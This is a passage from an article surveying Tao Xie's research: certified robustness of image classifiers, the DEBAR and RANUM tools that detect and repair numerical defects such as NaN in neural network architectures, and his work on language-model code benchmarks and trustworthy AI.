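Many real failures involve changes that no small pixel limit covers. A photograph of a car rotated by 10 degrees still shows a car, but most of its pixel values may be very different. Changes in brightness, which researchers have used to mislead driving systems, can have the same effect. In *TSS* (2020), equal first authors Linyi Li and Maurice Weber, with Rimanic and colleagues, adapted smoothing to such changes by randomly varying the transformation itself, such as the brightness or the amount of blur.

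Rotation and scaling need an extra step because software has to estimate colour values between the original pixels. The method samples many angles or scales and bounds how much the image can change between them. On ImageNet, it certified 30.4 percent of test images against any rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. This answers part of the objection, but someone still has to specify the transformation in advance, so the certificate does not protect against, for example, an unfamiliar object on the road.

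### Certified accuracy since 2022

As of 1 August 2022, the leaderboard in the survey by Li and colleagues listed a best certified accuracy of 40.06 percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It came from a network built so that its scores cannot change faster than its input. The best empirical defences kept more than 65 percent accuracy under strong attacks, and ordinary networks exceeded 90 percent on unattacked images. The gap between 40 and 65 percent may include some images that are safe but that the tools cannot certify, and others that are open to attacks nobody has found.

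Progress at 8/255 has been slow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reached 35.84 percent with a more conventional network, still below the 2022 figure. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) compared conventional networks but omitted this setting, because networks with a built-in limit on how fast their scores change were "the unquestioned state-of-the-art" there. At the smaller limit of 2/255, the distillation method reached 65.08 percent, compared with 60.5 percent for the best outright proof on the 2022 leaderboard. Smoothing had already reached 68.2 percent at that limit, but its certificates hold only with high confidence.

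Smoothing has improved too. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3 percent on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 0.75 and 32.7 percent on ImageNet at 1.5. The best double-sampling results from 2022 at the same radii were 42.1 and 28.1 percent, although the networks and training differed. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) beat the earlier CIFAR-10 results in the survey's benchmark. On ImageNet, methods using diffusion models, a type of image generator, still did better but took 9 to 12 times as long.

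*LipNeXt* (2026) showed that networks with built-in limits can be scaled to billions of parameters, the values set in training, and had the best results on nearly all of its small-image benchmarks. But in its experiments with extra training data, larger models were more accurate on unaltered images and had lower certified accuracy.

All these results are for image classifiers. Researchers had certified some language-processing networks against word substitutions by 2022, but Li and colleagues listed large language models as a direction for future work. A chatbot has no short list of labels to measure a margin between, and changing a single word, such as "not", can reverse a request's meaning. Smoothing uses only a model's final answers, so it could in principle certify a language model used as a classifier, for instance to flag harmful messages. At the usual sample size, that would take 100,000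 runs of the model for each message.

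## Defects in neural network code, and Xie's stated views on trustworthy AI

A neural network can also fail without being attacked. If an operation receives a value it can't handle, such as a divisor of zero, it produces infinity or "not a number" (NaN), which marks an undefined result. Almost any arithmetic on NaN gives NaN again, so it spreads through the network and leaves no usable answer. Xie worked on two tools that look for the flaws behind such failures, called numerical defects.

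These flaws are in the architecture, the program that defines a network's operations. Training adds the weights to complete the model. Every model trained from a defective architecture has the same defect, so it makes sense to check the architecture before spending money on training.

### DEBAR

In *Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2020) presented DEBAR as the first attempt to find such bugs in architectures by static analysis. Yuhao Zhang, then at Peking University, was the first of the six authors, and Xie was the last. The paper won a SIGSOFT distinguished paper award.

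DEBAR works out the range of values that each operation could receive and warns if the range includes an invalid one. Networks handle numbers in large arrays called tensors. Tracking a separate range for every number would take too long, so DEBAR divides each tensor into blocks and keeps one range per block. This loses detail and can cause false alarms. Suppose a block holds four numbers with ranges of −1 to 0, 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and −1 to 0. Their shared range is −1 to 2. If the network takes the logarithm of only the third number, the operation is safe, but DEBAR still warns because the shared range includes zero.

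Ranges also don't capture how values depend on each other. If x is between 1 and 3 and y is x + 1, then y − x is always 1. The two ranges alone allow values from −1 to 3, so dividing by y − x would look like a possible division by zero. DEBAR reduces this problem by tracking linear relations between values.

On architectures with known defects, DEBAR found every defect without a false alarm, taking at most 2.3 seconds per architecture. It was much less accurate on a second set of real-world architectures, where 230 of its 529 warnings were false alarms.

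### How RANUM detects a defect

RANUM, the second tool, also tries to prove that a suspected defect can cause a failure, and then suggests a repair. Linyi Li led the work and Xie was the corresponding author. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain RANUM in *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects*, using a small classifier with two inputs and two classes, taken from a real program.

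The classifier multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds a constant, called a bias, to each result to get two scores. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then takes the logarithm of each probability, and of 1 minus each probability, to calculate the cost, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

The user first states which values are possible. In the example, every input, weight and bias lies between −10 and 10. RANUM then follows these ranges through the program:

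| Operation | Range of results | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply inputs by weights | −200 to 200 | Each result is the sum of two products between −100 and 100 |
| Add the biases | −210 to 210 | A bias adds or subtracts up to 10 |
| Softmax | 0 to 1 | The results are probabilities |
| Subtract each probability from 1 | 0 to 1 | The probability may be anything from 0 to 1 |

In exact arithmetic, softmax never reaches 0 or 1, but the program stores numbers in 32 bits and rounds the most extreme results to 0 or 1. Both logarithms can therefore receive a zero, and RANUM flags them.

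This step extends DEBAR's method to programs that decide while running which operations to carry out, for example how many times to repeat a loop. Programs written with PyTorch, a widely used library, can do this, and DEBAR can't analyse those that do. RANUM traces back from each loop to everything that feeds into it and keeps a separate range for every number involved. Elsewhere it mostly uses shared ranges, which are faster.

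Li and colleagues tested both tools on 63 architectures from real programs, with 79 known defects. RANUM found all 79 and DEBAR found 48. The 31 that DEBAR missed were in PyTorch programs. RANUM's advantage therefore came from covering more kinds of program, and the test gives no evidence that it is better on the programs DEBAR could already handle. Every architecture had at least one defect, so the test also can't show how often either tool would flag an architecture without defects.

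### Confirming that the failure can happen

To confirm a warning, RANUM first looks for weights and inputs that make the operation fail. It tries 100 random combinations. If none causes a failure, it starts from the one that came closest and follows the gradient, much as an attacker does when making an adversarial example.

In the example, it finds weights of 5 and −5, biases of 0.9 and −0.9, and inputs of 10 and −10. These give the two classes scores of 100.9 and −100.9. The second class then has a probability of about 10^−88, which the computer rounds to zero. The network correctly gives the first class a probability of 1, but the cost is NaN because the formula multiplies zero by the logarithm of zero.

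Training might never produce those weights, though. An earlier tool, GRIST, stopped at this point, but RANUM also looks for a training example that would lead to them, using a method adapted from an attack that reconstructs private training data.

Suppose one weight starts at −0.1 and its bias at 0. RANUM finds a training example with inputs of 5.635 and −5.635, labelled as the first class. The untrained network gives that class a probability of 0.095, an error of 0.905. Training changes a weight by the error times the input times the learning rate, which is 1 here. The weight therefore rises by 0.905 × 5.635, or 5.1, to 5.0, and the bias rises by 0.905. After this one step, the network has the weights that fail on inputs of 10 and −10.

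Li and colleagues ran this search ten times for each defect. RANUM produced a working pair of training example and input in 733 of the 790 runs, or 92.78 percent. Random search succeeded in 82.15 percent and took an average of 334 seconds per run, compared with 17 for RANUM. The difference in success is smaller if one successful run in ten is enough to confirm a defect. RANUM confirmed 75 defects this way and random search 71, so RANUM's main advantages are speed and consistency.

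Six defects caused all of RANUM's failed runs. In four of them, operations such as taking a maximum gave the search little gradient information. The other two were divisions that fail only if the divisor is extremely close to zero, and such values are hard for the search to find.

These tests also use only one training step on one example, whereas real training uses many of both. A successful test therefore proves that the architecture can fail after some training, but not that it is likely to fail after normal training. Li and colleagues chose this setup deliberately, because a developer can trace a bad weight back to its cause after one step but not after thousands.

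### Suggesting a repair

Li and colleagues examined developers' repairs for 13 numerical defects and found that 12 amounted to keeping a value within limits. RANUM suggests such limits. The user chooses where to put them, and RANUM starts with the full range of possible values. In each round it narrows the range by 10 percent, shifts it away from the values that cause errors, and repeats the static analysis. It stops when the operation can no longer receive an invalid value.

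For the small classifier, RANUM can suggest keeping the inputs between −1 and 1, or keeping the numbers that enter the logarithms at 10^−38 or above. The second repair works because it replaces the zero. The first looks too weak. With the example's weights, inputs of 1 and −1 give scores of 10.9 and −10.9, and the first class's probability falls short of 1 by about 3 × 10^−10. A 32-bit number can't represent a value that close to 1, so the probability rounds to 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives zero again. The repair works in exact arithmetic but not in the program's arithmetic, which is the same weakness that Li, Xie and Li described in some robustness verifiers.

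The results depend heavily on where the user allows limits:

| Where RANUM may set limits | Defects repaired, out of 79 |
|---|---|
| Weights and inputs | 79 |
| Weights only | 72 |
| Inputs only | 37 |

A repair counted as successful if RANUM's own analysis found no remaining defect and 1,000 random samples caused no failure. Random samples could easily miss a rare rounding problem. The repairs can also be restrictive. With limits on both weights and inputs, RANUM needed about 30 rounds on average, enough to shrink the range to about 5 percent of its original width. Limits placed just before the failing operation do less harm because they change only values that would have been invalid anyway.

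Li and colleagues also compared RANUM's repairs with those of the programs' developers. They found the original projects for 53 of the 79 defects and decided that 13 of these needed no repair, for instance because the project always used the same weights. Of the remaining 40, they judged RANUM's repair better in 30 cases, equivalent in seven and worse in three. The 30 include cases in which the developers had made no repair, so RANUM beat or matched a human repair in fewer than the headline 37 of 40 cases. Two of the paper's authors made these judgements, first separately and then together.

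In two of the three worse cases, the developers had added a millionth to a logarithm's input, which avoids zero and still lets training adjust the weights that produced the input. RANUM could only impose a minimum on the input, which blocks that adjustment when the input falls below the minimum. In the third case, RANUM restricted some weights so tightly that the network would have lost much of its ability to learn.

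Li and colleagues advise developers to confirm a defect before repairing it, and say that an architecture may need no repair if RANUM finds no failing test. That advice is somewhat risky because RANUM never confirmed four of the 79 known defects.

### Wrong ranges and wrong answers

Both tools depend on the ranges they start from. For ResNet-50, a common image classifier, Li and colleagues suggest 0 to 1 for the brightness of each pixel and −1 to 1 for each weight. The first range follows from the image format, but the second only describes the weights that well-trained models typically have. If the user states too wide a range, the tools warn of failures that can't happen. If the range is too narrow, a real failure may lie outside it, where the analysis guarantees nothing.

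Neither tool checks whether a network's answer is right. A network that labels a cat as a dog with 99 percent confidence has still produced a valid number. Adversarial examples also lead to wrong answers with valid numbers, so an architecture without numerical defects can still be easy to fool. Certified robustness addresses that separate problem, but only for small changes to an input.

### Language models and other AI software

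Xie also co-wrote the paper on CoderEval, a benchmark that measures how well language models write code. He is the last of its ten authors, according to the reference list of *IFEvalCode* (2025). *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) dates the paper to the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering. CoderEval's first author, Hao Yu, had already written two papers with Xie in 2022.

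One of those papers, on Xie's own publication list, is closely related to his dissertation. It combines deep learning with a search through existing code to write assertions, the lines in a program that state what must be true at a given point. Pex could use assertions to check whether a program was correct, but a programmer had to supply them. A tool that writes them automatically would supply part of the missing specification, as long as the assertions describe what the program should do, not just what it does. The other paper examined and improved a dataset for testing whether deep learning can recognise pieces of code that do the same job.

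Two further joint papers deal with AI as part of a larger system. A 2020 paper studied the difficulties developers face in deploying deep learning software. A 2021 paper searched for situations in which a self-driving system breaks its requirements. A car can break a safety requirement even when its software has no numerical defects.

### Xie's own statements about AI

Most of what Xie has published about AI is joint work, so his views are hard to separate from those of his co-authors. For example, the introduction to the RANUM paper mentions fatal traffic accidents as a consequence of malfunctioning neural networks and calls reliability a serious concern. The paper has five authors, and the purpose of its introduction is to explain why the tool is useful.

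An exception is Xie (2018), a five-page paper he wrote alone for a symposium in Beijing. Its title, *Intelligent Software Engineering: Synergy Between AI and Software Engineering*, shows that he was already presenting the two fields as useful to each other two years before DEBAR.

Peking University lists trustworthy AI among Xie's research interests but doesn't define the term. In his published work, the term has mostly meant technical reliability, such as resistance to altered inputs and freedom from numerical defects.

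A search found no public statements by Xie, and no open letters signed by him, on AI governance or risks from advanced AI.
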